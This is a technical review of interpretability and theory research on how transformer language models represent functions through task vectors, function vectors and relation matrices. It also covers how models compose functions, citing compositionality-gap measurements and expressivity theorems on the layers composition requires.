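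Researchers typically average task vectors over many prompts, as *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) notes. Todd and colleagues' averaged vectors produce antonyms in both directions, which is even harder to reconcile with the idea that a task vector is a blend of examples. A blend of that many examples would pair the average input with the average answer. For antonyms these are nearly the same, because either word of a pair can be the input, so the blend would look like an instruction to copy the input.

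A real transformer can get around the limit because it adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Suppose that the vector for a letter is the sum of a part for its identity and a part for its case, and that case lies along a single direction $e$ of length one, positive for capitals and negative for lower case. The operation

$$s \;\to\; s - 2(e \cdot s)\,e$$

reverses the case of every letter and leaves its identity alone. The change it makes to $s$ has rank one. In Dong and colleagues' linear model, the half of the vector that holds the answer starts out empty, so nothing carries the letter's identity across. In Llama, attention can bring the whole letter to the final position, and later layers can then alter part of it. Antonyms might work similarly if many pairs share an axis, such as more against less.

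Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not capture the complexity of real models, including multi-head attention and normalisation. Llama also has MLP layers, which can respond differently to an English word and a French one. The proof therefore establishes a limit for a small linear system under particular constraints. Llama's failures are consistent with that limit, but the proof does not show that it applies to a full transformer.

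### Relations as matrices

Research on facts shows what a mapping supplied by the weights might look like. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how GPT-J completes sentences like "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". By the middle layers, the state at "Davis", $s$, has gathered information about the musician. The model uses it to build the final state, $o$, from which it predicts "trumpet". The layers in between are nonlinear, but for a given relation $r$ their combined effect might still be close to a matrix plus an offset:

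$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

Hernandez and colleagues found the matrix using the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output number changes when one input number changes slightly. They averaged the Jacobians for eight subjects of the same relation, such as eight musicians, and obtained the offset the same way. The constant $\beta$ is greater than one because the averaged matrix underestimates how strongly the output changes.

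The test covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, counting only facts that the model itself got right. For 48 per cent of the relations, the formula gave the same top word as the model for most subjects. An offset with no matrix did worse for every type of relation, as did a matrix fitted to the same eight examples by ordinary regression.

Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the formula to calculate how the state at "Davis" would have to change for the model to answer "guitar", as it does for Cat Stevens. They then put the altered state into the model. Such edits could control the output, which is evidence that the matrices describe something the model uses. When inverting a matrix, they kept only its strongest directions, because the weak ones would otherwise have dominated the result. The useful part of a relation may therefore have a fairly low rank, but the rank must be greater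 than one, since "trumpet", "guitar" and "tuba" need outputs in different directions.

The formula failed for some relations that GPT-J answered accurately, including a company's chief executive and the task a tool performs. GPT-J seems to use a nonlinear computation for these. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that models use a linear computation for some facts but not for others that look similar.

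The later paper *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a matrix and an offset for each relation on 80 per cent of the subjects, which is much more data than eight examples, and tested them on the rest. Mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, it was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. So answers can be present in linear form even when eight examples don't reveal them. But a trained matrix can extract information the model doesn't use, whereas the Jacobian describes the model's own computation.

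*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for relations between word forms, the matrix worked nearly as well without the offset. This is the reverse of a word offset, which has no matrix. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses a much stricter definition of linearity than Hernandez and colleagues, who only required the top word to match. Its definition requires a linear classifier to reproduce the model's exact probabilities for a set of possible answers, using only the model's state for the subject.

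The mappings are in the weights, and none of these matrices exists as an activation. The words "plays the" make the model apply one mapping to the state at "Davis", and "was born in" would make it apply another to the same state. This fits the view of functions as references, because the prompt only has to select the mapping.

### Letting the vector depend on the query

Comparing a fixed vector with one that changes with the query is another way to measure what the fixed vector lacks. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) made this comparison in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, on eight tasks that involve sorting short texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. For each query, they compared Llama 3.1 8B's final state with and without 30 examples in the prompt. The difference between the two states is the effect of the examples,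 which a perfect task vector would reproduce.

They tried three ways to predict this difference from unlabelled queries. The simplest used a fixed vector, the average difference over all the queries. The second applied a matrix $W$ to the query's final state, $h$, so that the model received $h + Wh$. The third applied a small nonlinear network to the same state. The other rows in the table are for comparison.

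| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query alone | 63.5% |
| Fixed vector after the last layer | 55.7% |
| Linear map after the last layer | 75.2% |
| Two-layer network after the last layer | 77.7% |
| Task vector built by Hendel and colleagues' method | 70.8% |
| 30 examples in the prompt | 82.7% |

Adding the fixed vector gave worse results than adding no vector, while the linear map closed more than half of the gap to performance with examples. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the vector has to depend on the query. This is certainly true after the last layer, where only the output layer remains. A fixed vector added there changes a given category's score by the same amount for every text, so it can only correct a general bias towards some categories.

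The conclusion doesn't extend to earlier layers. Hendel and colleagues' task vector is also the same for every query, yet it reached 70.8 per cent, probably because it enters the model earlier, where the remaining layers can combine it with the text. The comparison between the two fixed vectors wasn't equal, because Kwon and colleagues chose the task vector's layer separately for each task using labelled examples. Still, the same amount of information seems to help much more when the model has layers left to act on it.

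The linear map's success is weak evidence of how large a mapping the model needs. Kwon and colleagues fitted the matrix to 256 queries, which limits its rank to 256 out of a possible 4,096. With 64 queries, and so a rank of at most 64, accuracy was 72.2 per cent. But the tasks had between 2 and 14 categories, and choosing among so few answers doesn't take many independent directions. On school mathematics problems, which need long answers, applying the map at every token raised accuracy from 22.3 to 28.6 per cent, compared with 49.7 per cent for examples in the prompt. The researchers also built the matrix outside the model, so it describes how the effect of the examples varies with the query but isn't evidence that the model stores such a matrix in its activations.

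### The extracted vector or the model?

If extraction limits task vectors, vectors made another way should do better. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, tested this by training vectors instead. They added a vector to the model's state and adjusted its numbers by gradient descent until the model gave the right answers, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The seven tasks were giving antonyms, naming capital cities, giving a word's first letter in upper case, and four kinds of text classification.

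In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors beat the extracted ones at every layer. In early layers they were at least as accurate as prompting with eight examples, which averaged slightly under 80 per cent. For judging film reviews, one trained vector of 4,096 numbers reached 92.9 per cent, while a standard fine-tuning method that adjusted twice as many numbers reached 91.6 per cent. Trained vectors also kept some of their effect in late layers, where extracted ones had almost none. The steep drop that Todd and colleagues observed therefore comes partly from using extracted vectors. However, a late vector could also succeed on the classification tasks just by correcting a bias, as a vector added after the last layer can.

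These results show that a single trained vector can make a model do more than extracted vectors do, but not that the model represents functions by such vectors in ordinary use, because training can find a vector that no prompt would produce. Yang, Cho and colleagues got further gains from separate vectors at several positions, so a single vector didn't bring out everything the model could do.

On this evidence, the limit lies mainly in the extracted vector. Llama can switch the case of any letter when the examples are in the prompt, so the model has the function. The failure occurs when a single state is taken after one query and moved to another. It may still be that no single vector can carry a two-way task, because none of the vectors was trained on a task whose direction depends on the query. Training one to switch letters between upper and lower case would settle this. If it worked,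 4,096 numbers would be enough to call up a function that depends on its argument, although they are far too few to contain a general linear map. If it failed in every layer while the examples still worked, the model would need more than one vector to represent that function, whatever the method of extraction.

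## How functions are combined

Adding ten to 5 and then doubling the result gives 30, while doubling 5 and then adding ten gives 20. To represent a combination of two functions, a model therefore has to represent their order as well. If it held each function as a vector and simply added the two, the order would disappear, because

$$v_{\text{add ten}} + v_{\text{double}} = v_{\text{double}} + v_{\text{add ten}}$$

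Summing primitive concepts also loses their order, but this matters more for functions, because the output of one function is often the argument of the next.

A transformer could control the order of two functions by writing their vectors at different layers. For example, heads in layer 8 could write the vector for "add ten", the next few layers could carry out the addition, and heads in layer 15 could then write the vector for "double". The sum of the two vectors is the same in either order, but the layers in between act only on the first, so the model adds ten before it doubles. This requires the model to finish the first function with enough layers left for the second. Alternatively, the vector itself could encode the order.

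### Binding vectors in order

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways of building order into a vector. One is *matrix binding*, which multiplies each vector by a different fixed matrix before adding them:

$$r = Ax + By$$

Let $x$ be the function to apply first and $y$ the one to apply second. In a model with four dimensions, "add ten" might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "double" (0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose that $A$ leaves a vector unchanged and $B$ swaps its first two numbers with its last two. The two orders then have different representations:

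| Operations | $Ax$ | $By$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add ten, then double | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Double, then add ten | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

A later layer can check whether "double" comes second by taking the dot product of $r$ with (0, 0, 0, 1), which is 1 in the first row and 0 in the second. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the two places can share coordinates, because different random matrices send the same vector in nearly perpendicular directions. Sharing adds some noise, which increases as the list gets longer.

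Matrix binding can also represent nested operations, so it can distinguish (2 + 3) × 4 from 2 + (3 × 4). Each part of the expression is represented by the vector $M_1c_1 + M_2c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the vectors for its two components, and this vector can in turn be a component of a larger part. Because $M_1M_2$ generally differs from $M_2M_1$, each position in the expression is encoded differently.

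Other schemes spread the information over several tokens. The state at one token might contain a pointer to another token's position, or two states might share an arbitrary identifier that links them. Such an identifier means nothing by itself, so a search for interpretable directions could miss it. Zhang and McCoy used outer products to bind roles to fillers. The outer product of two vectors is a matrix, so a model would have to compress it to fit it into the residual stream.

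Attention works somewhat like matrix binding, because each head multiplies what it copies by its own matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the resemblance isn't exact, because a head's matrix has a low rank, different heads may not write in nearly perpendicular directions, and transformers also contain nonlinear steps. They call their arguments conjectural, and their survey doesn't show that language models combine functions in any of these ways.

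If models use matrix binding, function vectors are harder to find, because "double" would have one vector when it comes first, $Av$, and another when it comes second, $Bv$. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. They might be one reason function vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Researchers could test this by looking for a single matrix that maps every relation's open-ended vector to its multiple-choice vector.

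### Arithmetic on function vectors

Even without binding, plain addition may be enough for some combinations. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". The model could copy the first item (Italy), copy the last (France), give the capital of the first (Rome) or give the capital of the last (Paris). They extracted function vectors for the first three tasks and used them to build a vector for the fourth:

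$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

If each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that determines what to do with it, the subtraction removes the parts for "first" and "copy" and leaves those for "last" and "capital". They built vectors for seven other tasks in the same way and inserted them into prompts without examples. The scores for these tests, unlike most of their other scores, cover all queries, including those the model gets wrong when it is given examples.

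| Task on the last item | GPT-J, ten examples | GPT-J, extracted vector | GPT-J, combined vector | Llama 2 70B, extracted vector | Llama 2 70B, combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 43% | 47% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% | 93% | 95% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 91% | 94% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 13% | 17% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 93% | 94% |
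| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 69% | 69% |
| Capitalised first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% | 60% | 68% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% | 34% | 34% |

On the capitals task, GPT-J answered correctly four times as often with the combined vector as with the vector extracted from that task, and nearly twice as often as with ten examples. But in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy was 37 per cent with the combined vector and 73 per cent with the extracted one. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the combined vector matched or slightly beat the extracted one on all eight tasks. Both vectors failed at translation, which the model did correctly 84 per cent of the time with examples. A combined vector can therefore do poorly because of a weakness in function vectors generally, rather than because of the arithmetic used to combine them.

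Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see what the experiment tests. For any task $X$,

$$v^*_{\text{Last-}X} = v_{\text{First-}X} + (v_{\text{Last-Copy}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}})$$

The expression in brackets is the same for all eight tasks. The test is whether adding one fixed vector turns every "first" task into its "last" counterpart, much as it can turn "king" into "queen". Where this works, the vectors for functions have the same kind of geometry as word vectors, even when a function, such as "antonym", can't be expressed as a fixed offset between word vectors.

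Todd and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic works because the model uses separate mechanisms to select a word and to transform it. This fits with the filter heads that Sharma and colleagues found, which select an item from a list and seem to be distinct from function vector heads. But Todd and colleagues compare the combined vector only with the extracted one and with examples, and don't use the ordinary country-to-capital vector as a control. That vector might produce "Paris" without any instruction to choose the last country, because the last country is also the one closest to the end of the prompt.

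The tasks also don't test whether the order of the steps matters. Choosing the last country and then naming its capital gives Paris, as does naming all five capitals and then choosing the last. A plain sum of the vectors is sufficient when both orders give the same answer. A harder test would be to use vectors for the single steps to build "add ten, then double" and "double, then add ten", which give different results.

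### Selecting what "not" applies to

Negation requires a harder kind of selection. In "I do not call customer service often", "not" negates "call customer service often", which linguists call its *scope*. A model has to identify the scope to interpret the sentence correctly.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether vectors can make a model identify negating words and their scope. They used sentences from online reviews containing "not", "no" or "n't", and extracted function vectors and task vectors from GPT-J and Qwen3 4B. In one task, the model had to extract the negating word. In the other tasks, that word was already marked, and the model had to give its scope by copying the scope, putting brackets around it or naming its last word.

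Without examples in the prompt, the vectors for finding the negating word reached up to about 90 per cent accuracy in GPT-J and 80 per cent in Qwen, while the vectors for finding the scope reached between 0 and 50 per cent. As in most of the tests by Todd and colleagues, these percentages count only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten examples.

The success with negating words is weak evidence of selection, because there are only three possible answers and a vector that just promoted "not" could score well without selecting anything from the sentence. Even with ten examples, the two models answered 62.0 and 64.3 per cent of these questions correctly, slightly below the 64.7 per cent scored by a baseline meant to detect simple heuristics.

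Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the results on scope may be poor because the models don't infer from the examples that they should extract several words, or because they lack the concept of scope. Answer length can't fully explain the results, because the vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the answer was only the last word. Another possibility is that scope depends on sentence structure, and a fixed vector can't specify which words to select unless the model has already parsed the sentence.

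Task vectors worked better than function vectors on scope, especially in later layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that this may be because a task vector replaces the state and so can overwrite what earlier layers have computed, while a function vector is only added to it. Replacing the state also makes late task vectors harder to interpret, since a state taken near the output may already contain an answer.

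### Building blocks of longer reasoning

The tasks so far take one or two steps, but models can also write out long solutions that repeat certain steps many times. In *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) looked for vectors that trigger such steps, which they call algorithmic primitives. These are basic operations, so this report counts them as functions rather than primitive concepts. The team studied Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of it trained for reasoning. Their main task was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start.

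They recorded Phi-4's state at layer 17 for every token of several written solutions and sorted the states into 50 clusters. They could often guess what the model was doing in a cluster by reading the text around its tokens. One cluster appeared where a solution moved to the nearest city, another just before a new route, and a third where the text compared or checked routes. They turned a cluster into a vector by adapting the method of Todd and colleagues, combining the average outputs of 35 attention heads over the cluster's tokens.

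Adding these vectors to Phi-4 mostly had the expected effects. The nearest-city vector raised the proportion of routes built by that rule by 56 per cent over the baseline, and the new-route vector raised the number of routes by 144 per cent. Adding a vector for computing distances made the model compute a route's length sooner, and subtracting it made this step less likely. Unlike subtracting the vector for capitalising words in Merullo and colleagues' experiments, this suppressed the operation without running its inverse, as one would expect if the vector refers to a procedure.

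However, the effects weren't very specific. The vector for giving a final answer also raised the number of routes by 35 per cent and the proportion that followed the nearest-city rule by 23 per cent. All six vectors in the main comparison made the model compute distances sooner. The reported figures are also the largest effects across several layers and strengths, so a typical insertion would have a smaller effect.

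Lippl and colleagues also added two vectors. They gave Llama 3 8B two paths through a network, with rewards for some of the points, and asked which path's endpoint had the higher reward. In one prompt, the first path ends at A, with a reward of 65, and the second at V, with a reward of 15, so the answer is A. Y has a higher reward, 75, but neither path ends there. When they added the vector for finding the end of a path to the vector for comparing rewards, the model did as well without examples as it normally did with them. The effect was weaker in both versions of Phi-4.

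This combination depends on order, since the model has to find the endpoints before it can compare their rewards. The sum of the vectors doesn't have to specify the order, because only one order makes sense and the model can work it out from what each function needs as input. In the longer solutions, the order comes from the text. The model writes down a route, then its length, then a comparison, and each result is available as input for the next step.

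Some vectors also worked outside the task they came from. Vectors taken from simple prompts about naming the first or last point of a path made Phi-4 more likely to name the corresponding city when inserted after a route in the travelling salesperson problem. Vectors taken from solutions to problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, made Phi-4 produce more routes and use the nearest-city rule more often. The first result is good evidence of transfer because the effect is specific. The second is weaker evidence because a vector for planning a final answer has no obvious connection with the nearest-city rule. The AIME vectors may simply make Phi-4 write more like its reasoning version, which uses that rule more often.

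### When both steps work but the combination fails

None of this arithmetic shows how a model combines functions by itself. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied this with 18 tasks of the form $g(f(x))$, where a model has to go from $x$ to the final answer without writing anything in between. For example:

| Functions | $x$ | $f(x)$ | $g(f(x))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
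| Antonym, then Spanish | bogus | authentic | auténtico |
| Author, then birth year | The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas | John Boyne | 1971 |
| Country, then capital | Taq-i Kisra | Iraq | Baghdad |
| Add ten, then double | 699 | 709 | 1418 |

They gave each model ten examples of $x$ and $g(f(x))$ and a new $x$. In separate prompts, they tested the steps from $x$ to $f(x)$ and from $f(x)$ to $g(f(x))$. The *compositionality gap* is the share of cases in which the model gets both steps right but the combination wrong. In Llama 3 3B, it ranged from 20 to 100 per cent depending on the task. A wider comparison used four of the tasks, with 100 questions each:

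| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but with diminishing returns, and the gap didn't shrink between the Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two reasoning models could use up to 2,000 tokens to work out an answer, so they could write down $f(x)$ before applying $g$. How much this explains o4-mini's lower gap is unclear, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's details and it may differ from GPT-4o in other ways. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show how large the gap is in current models.

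Part of the gap may arise because the model has to infer the task from examples that show only the input and the final output. Given "699, 1418", for instance, it has to infer "add ten, then double" before it can apply it. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

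Small models also often fail when an ordinary question states both steps. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of facts. The models answered at least 19 of the 20 questions about each single step but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions. A typical mistake was to give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. The model found the right intermediate item but gave it as the answer instead of applying the second function to it.

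### With and without a visible middle step

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for signs that Llama 3 3B had computed $f(x)$ in the cases where it got the combination right. They applied the logit lens to every token of the query at every layer and recorded the best rank of $x$, $f(x)$ and $g(f(x))$. If the model works step by step, $f(x)$ should become visible before $g(f(x))$. They left out six tasks because the model solved too few cases in them.

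For some tasks, the intermediate answer was easy to see. When the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English one, the English antonym appeared first. But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared. Whether the intermediate answer appeared could differ even between tasks with the same structure, such as adding 10 and then doubling, and adding 100 and then doubling. Most individual cases were clear, with an intermediate answer either reaching the top two places at some layer or never reaching the top ten in 82 per cent of them. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models use two mechanisms, one that works through the steps and one that goes directly from $x$ to the answer.

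Models were not much more likely to succeed when the intermediate answer was visible. Across tasks, the strength of that answer accounted for only 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and it was often visible when the model got the final answer wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites other studies in which a model retrieved the intermediate answer but its higher layers often failed to use it. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that the second step is the bottleneck, since larger models show clearer signs of completing the first step but do little better at the second.

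One reason could be that an item has a different vector as the result of one function than as the argument of another, as matrix binding would predict. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* describes an attempt to align the two vectors by training a model to map each intermediate item to itself. This training let the model answer new two-step questions, but the method's developers think it encouraged a direct shortcut from the subject to the answer rather than real two-step reasoning.

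The problem also seems specific to facts stored in the weights. According to *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), earlier work found that these failures don't extend to facts given in the prompt. That would make sense if the difficulty is looking up a second stored fact late in the network, because attention can access facts in the prompt at every layer.

### Why some tasks take the direct route

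Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model skips the middle step when the whole combination is close to a word offset. For each task, they looked for one vector $t$ that comes closest to satisfying

$$u_{g(f(x))} \approx e_x + t$$

where $e_x$ is the input vector for $x$, averaged over its tokens, and $u_{g(f(x))}$ is the output layer's vector for the first token of the answer. They fitted $t$ on 100 examples and measured how well it worked on the rest. The better an offset described a task, the less visible its middle step was. The relationship was strong, with $r^2 = 0.65$, which means that the fit of the offset accounts for 65 per cent of the variation between tasks. It was about as strong on average in four other models.

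This is a correlation across about a dozen tasks, and it depends on the decoding method. $r^2$ fell to 0.30 with a different method, which inserts the state into a prompt designed to make the model repeat it as a word. The fit of the offset may also be weak evidence about the mapping itself. If the answers to a task all have similar vectors, as birth years might, a single offset can come close to all of them without linking each film to the right year.

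If the explanation is right, however, it affects what should count as one function. "The birth year of a film's director" combines two functions in English, but the model may have learned it as one. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's basic functions are whatever training has caused it to represent well, and that it works step by step only when it lacks such a representation. A search for separate "director of" and "birth year of" vectors could then fail on this task even if the model represents both functions in other contexts.

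### Is the missing step really missing?

The model may have computed $f(x)$ even when the logit lens doesn't reveal it, since the lens shows only what the output layer can decode. The researchers also had to represent each answer by its first token, so they looked for "Martin" rather than "Martin Scorsese". A model could easily represent the director without making his first name a likely next word. Antonyms are less likely to cause this problem, since most are single words.

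Whether a model goes through the middle step may also depend on whether the prompt names it. Khandelwal and Pavlick usually left the functions unnamed so as not to push the model towards working step by step. Earlier studies of two-step facts used questions that name both functions, such as "The mother of the singer of". The prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas also named both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on its representation of Texas to answer it.

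Khandelwal and Pavlick used activation patching to test whether the intermediate steps that can be decoded affect the answer. They took a state from a run in which the model was translating the antonym of one word into German, at the point where the antonym was easiest to decode. They inserted it into a run in which the model was translating the antonym of another word into Spanish. If the state carries the antonym, the model should now favour the Spanish translation of the antonym from the German run.

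The score of the Spanish word for the new antonym rose by 0.20, which shows that the inserted state carried the antonym and that the Spanish run could use it. The score of the German word also rose, by 0.24, so the state contained something about German as well, possibly the German word itself or a function vector for translating into German. The score of the original answer fell by 0.95, so the patch disrupted the original computation far more than it redirected it.

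The effects were smaller in tasks about the headquarters or chief executive of a product's manufacturer, but they were larger when a middle step was visible than when it wasn't. This difference supports the idea of two mechanisms. In one pair of arithmetic tasks, the inserted state seemed to carry only the final answer from the other run, so the model can't always reuse a middle step that can be decoded.

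The patching can't show whether the model computes $f(x)$ in the direct cases. The researchers inserted the state at the layer and position where middle steps were usually most visible, and a model that computes $f(x)$ elsewhere might not respond to a change there. A better test would be to remove information about the director from every state, keep the information about the film, and check whether the model still gives the right year.

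*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied CODI, a model that reasons through a series of internal vectors instead of writing its steps as text. On tasks with two or three steps, each intermediate value could be decoded from these vectors, but with four or more steps, only the last one or two values could be decoded reliably. CODI may skip the earlier values, or it may hold them in a form that the decoder can't read.

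## What theorems say about evaluating and composing functions

When a model fails to combine two functions, an experiment can't show whether better training would have helped or whether no setting of the weights would give the right answers. Researchers study whether such weights exist, a question called *expressivity*, by proving theorems about idealised transformers. A theorem may prove that suitable weights exist, although training may never find them (a positive result), or that a model below a certain size must get some cases wrong however it is trained (a negative result).

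### Functions written out as tables

The functions in these theorems are mostly tables that the prompt spells out in full. In *function evaluation*, the prompt contains a table for a function $f$ and an input $i$, and the model has to output $f(i)$. Here is a table with five entries:

| $i$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(i)$ | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

For the input 1, the answer is 3. In *k-fold composition*, the model has to apply a function $k$ times, using each output as the next input. Starting from 1, twofold composition gives $f(f(1)) = f(3) = 2$, and fourfold composition gives 4. The prompt can also contain a different table for each step. For example, the first table might list people's mothers and the second people's professions, and the model has to find the profession of John's mother.

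An attention head is well suited to evaluating a function. If the state at each position holds both an input and its output, the head only has to find the input that matches the one at the last token and copy its output. In *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025) constructed a one-layer transformer that does this with a single head and vectors of only four numbers. It represents each input as an angle on a circle, so the dot product of two inputs is largest when they are equal. With more inputs, the angles are closer together, so the model needs more precise numbers but not longer vectors.

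In ordinary text, the input and the output are usually separate tokens. Hampe and colleagues proved that one layer then needs far more capacity. With a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, the number of heads times the width times the precision must grow in proportion to $N \log N$. Two small layers are enough, because the first can copy each input to the position of its output, as previous-token heads do for induction.

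### Why one layer can't always compose two functions

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied prompts that contain a table for $g$, a table for $f$ and an input $x$. A single attention layer has to produce $f(g(x))$ at the token for $x$. Their argument uses three imaginary people. Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$, and Xavier knows $x$ and has to give the answer. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other, and he can't reply.

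Grace can send $g(x)$. Faye doesn't know $g(x)$, so she can't tell which entry of her table Xavier needs and has to send the whole table. The table has $n$ entries, each with $n$ possible values, so there are $n^n$ possible tables, and describing one takes $\log_2 n^n = n \log_2 n$ bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two different tables must produce the same message. Xavier can't tell those tables apart, so he will be wrong about one of them if they differ at entry $g(x)$.

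An attention head works under the same restriction. Its output at the token for $x$ is a weighted average over all tokens, which splits into the contributions of the three people:

$$y = \frac{F + G + X}{F' + G' + X'}$$

$F$ is the weighted sum of what the head copies from the tokens for $f$, and $F'$ is the sum of their weights. Everything that reaches the token for $x$ from the table for $f$ has to pass through these two quantities. $F$ consists of $d$ numbers and $F'$ is one more, so the layer can't compose every pair of functions correctly if

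$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ is the number of dimensions in each head's output, $p$ is the number of bits per number, and $n$ is the number of entries in each table. A layer with GPT-J's dimensions has 16 heads of 256 dimensions each. With 16-bit numbers, the left side is $16 \times 257 \times 16 = 65{,}792$ bits. The right side exceeds this when the tables have more than about 5,300 entries.

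The theorem also gives a minimum error rate for random tables and inputs. A layer that falls short by $R$ bits answers incorrectly with a probability of at least $R/(3n \log_2 n)$. For the same layer and tables of 10,000 entries, this minimum is about 17 per cent. It never exceeds a third for tables of any size.

These numbers are less of a problem for real models than they may seem. A prompt containing two tables of 5,300 entries would far exceed GPT-J's context window, and GPT-J has 28 layers rather than one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not hold for multiple layers.

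They also point out that the proof hardly depends on $g$. A single layer fails even at evaluation if the answer has to appear at a token that doesn't contain the input. Suppose a prompt lists the birthplaces of many famous people, ends with "where was Einstein born?" and requires the answer at the last token. In the first layer, the state at that token contains nothing about Einstein, so the head can't give his entry more weight than the others.

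Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, proved that one layer fails at composition even with infinitely precise arithmetic, unless its heads, width or MLP grow at least as fast as some power of $n$. A number with infinitely many digits could encode a whole table, so the proof can't rely on counting bits. It uses the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which adjusting a system's parameters can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A system with few parameters and few arithmetic operations has a low VC dimension, no matter how many digits each parameter has. But the table for $f$ can contain any pattern of answers to $n$ questions, so a layer that composes functions needs a VC dimension of at least $n$.

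Two ordinary layers can compose two functions. So can one layer of *Strassen attention*, which Kozachinskiy and colleagues designed to score groups of three tokens together. Such a layer can link $x$ to its entry in the table for $g$ and to the matching entry for $f$ in one step. But *Poly-attention* (2026) proves that one Strassen layer needs nearly $n$ heads to compose three functions. The limit therefore depends on how many entries the attention mechanism can link together in one layer.

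### How many layers a chain of functions needs

Two layers can apply two functions one after the other, so $k$ functions might seem to need about $k$ layers. A model can sometimes manage with far fewer by composing the table with itself. In the first layer, every entry looks up the entry that its own output points to, which gives a table for applying $f$ twice. Another layer doubles this to four applications:

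| $i$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Twice | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Four times | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

A third layer would reach eight applications, so $k$-fold composition takes on the order of $\log k$ layers. However, entry 1 has to attend to entry 3, which comes later in the prompt. Full attention allows this, but most language models use masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

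Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved that masking can rule out the shortcut. In their variant of the task, the prompt lists the functions in reverse order of application, and each function after the first takes a second argument that appears only at the end of the prompt. With masking, the tokens of a table can't attend to these arguments, so the model can't combine the tables in advance. For any fixed $k$, a small masked transformer with $k$ layers can't solve the task for $k$ functions on long enough prompts, while one with $k+1$ layers can. With full attention, every table entry can attend to the second arguments first, and on the order of $\log k$ layers are enough.

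This theorem concerns growth, and it has no force at realistic sizes. It applies when

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4k}}$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. With GPT-J's dimensions and 16-bit numbers, $Hdp$ is $2^{16}$. For a single layer, the prompt would then need at least $2^{256}$ tokens, or about $10^{77}$, and for two layers it would need $2^{4096}$. The failures that researchers observe in ordinary prompts must have other causes, or else the true limit is much stricter than the one that Chen and colleagues could prove.

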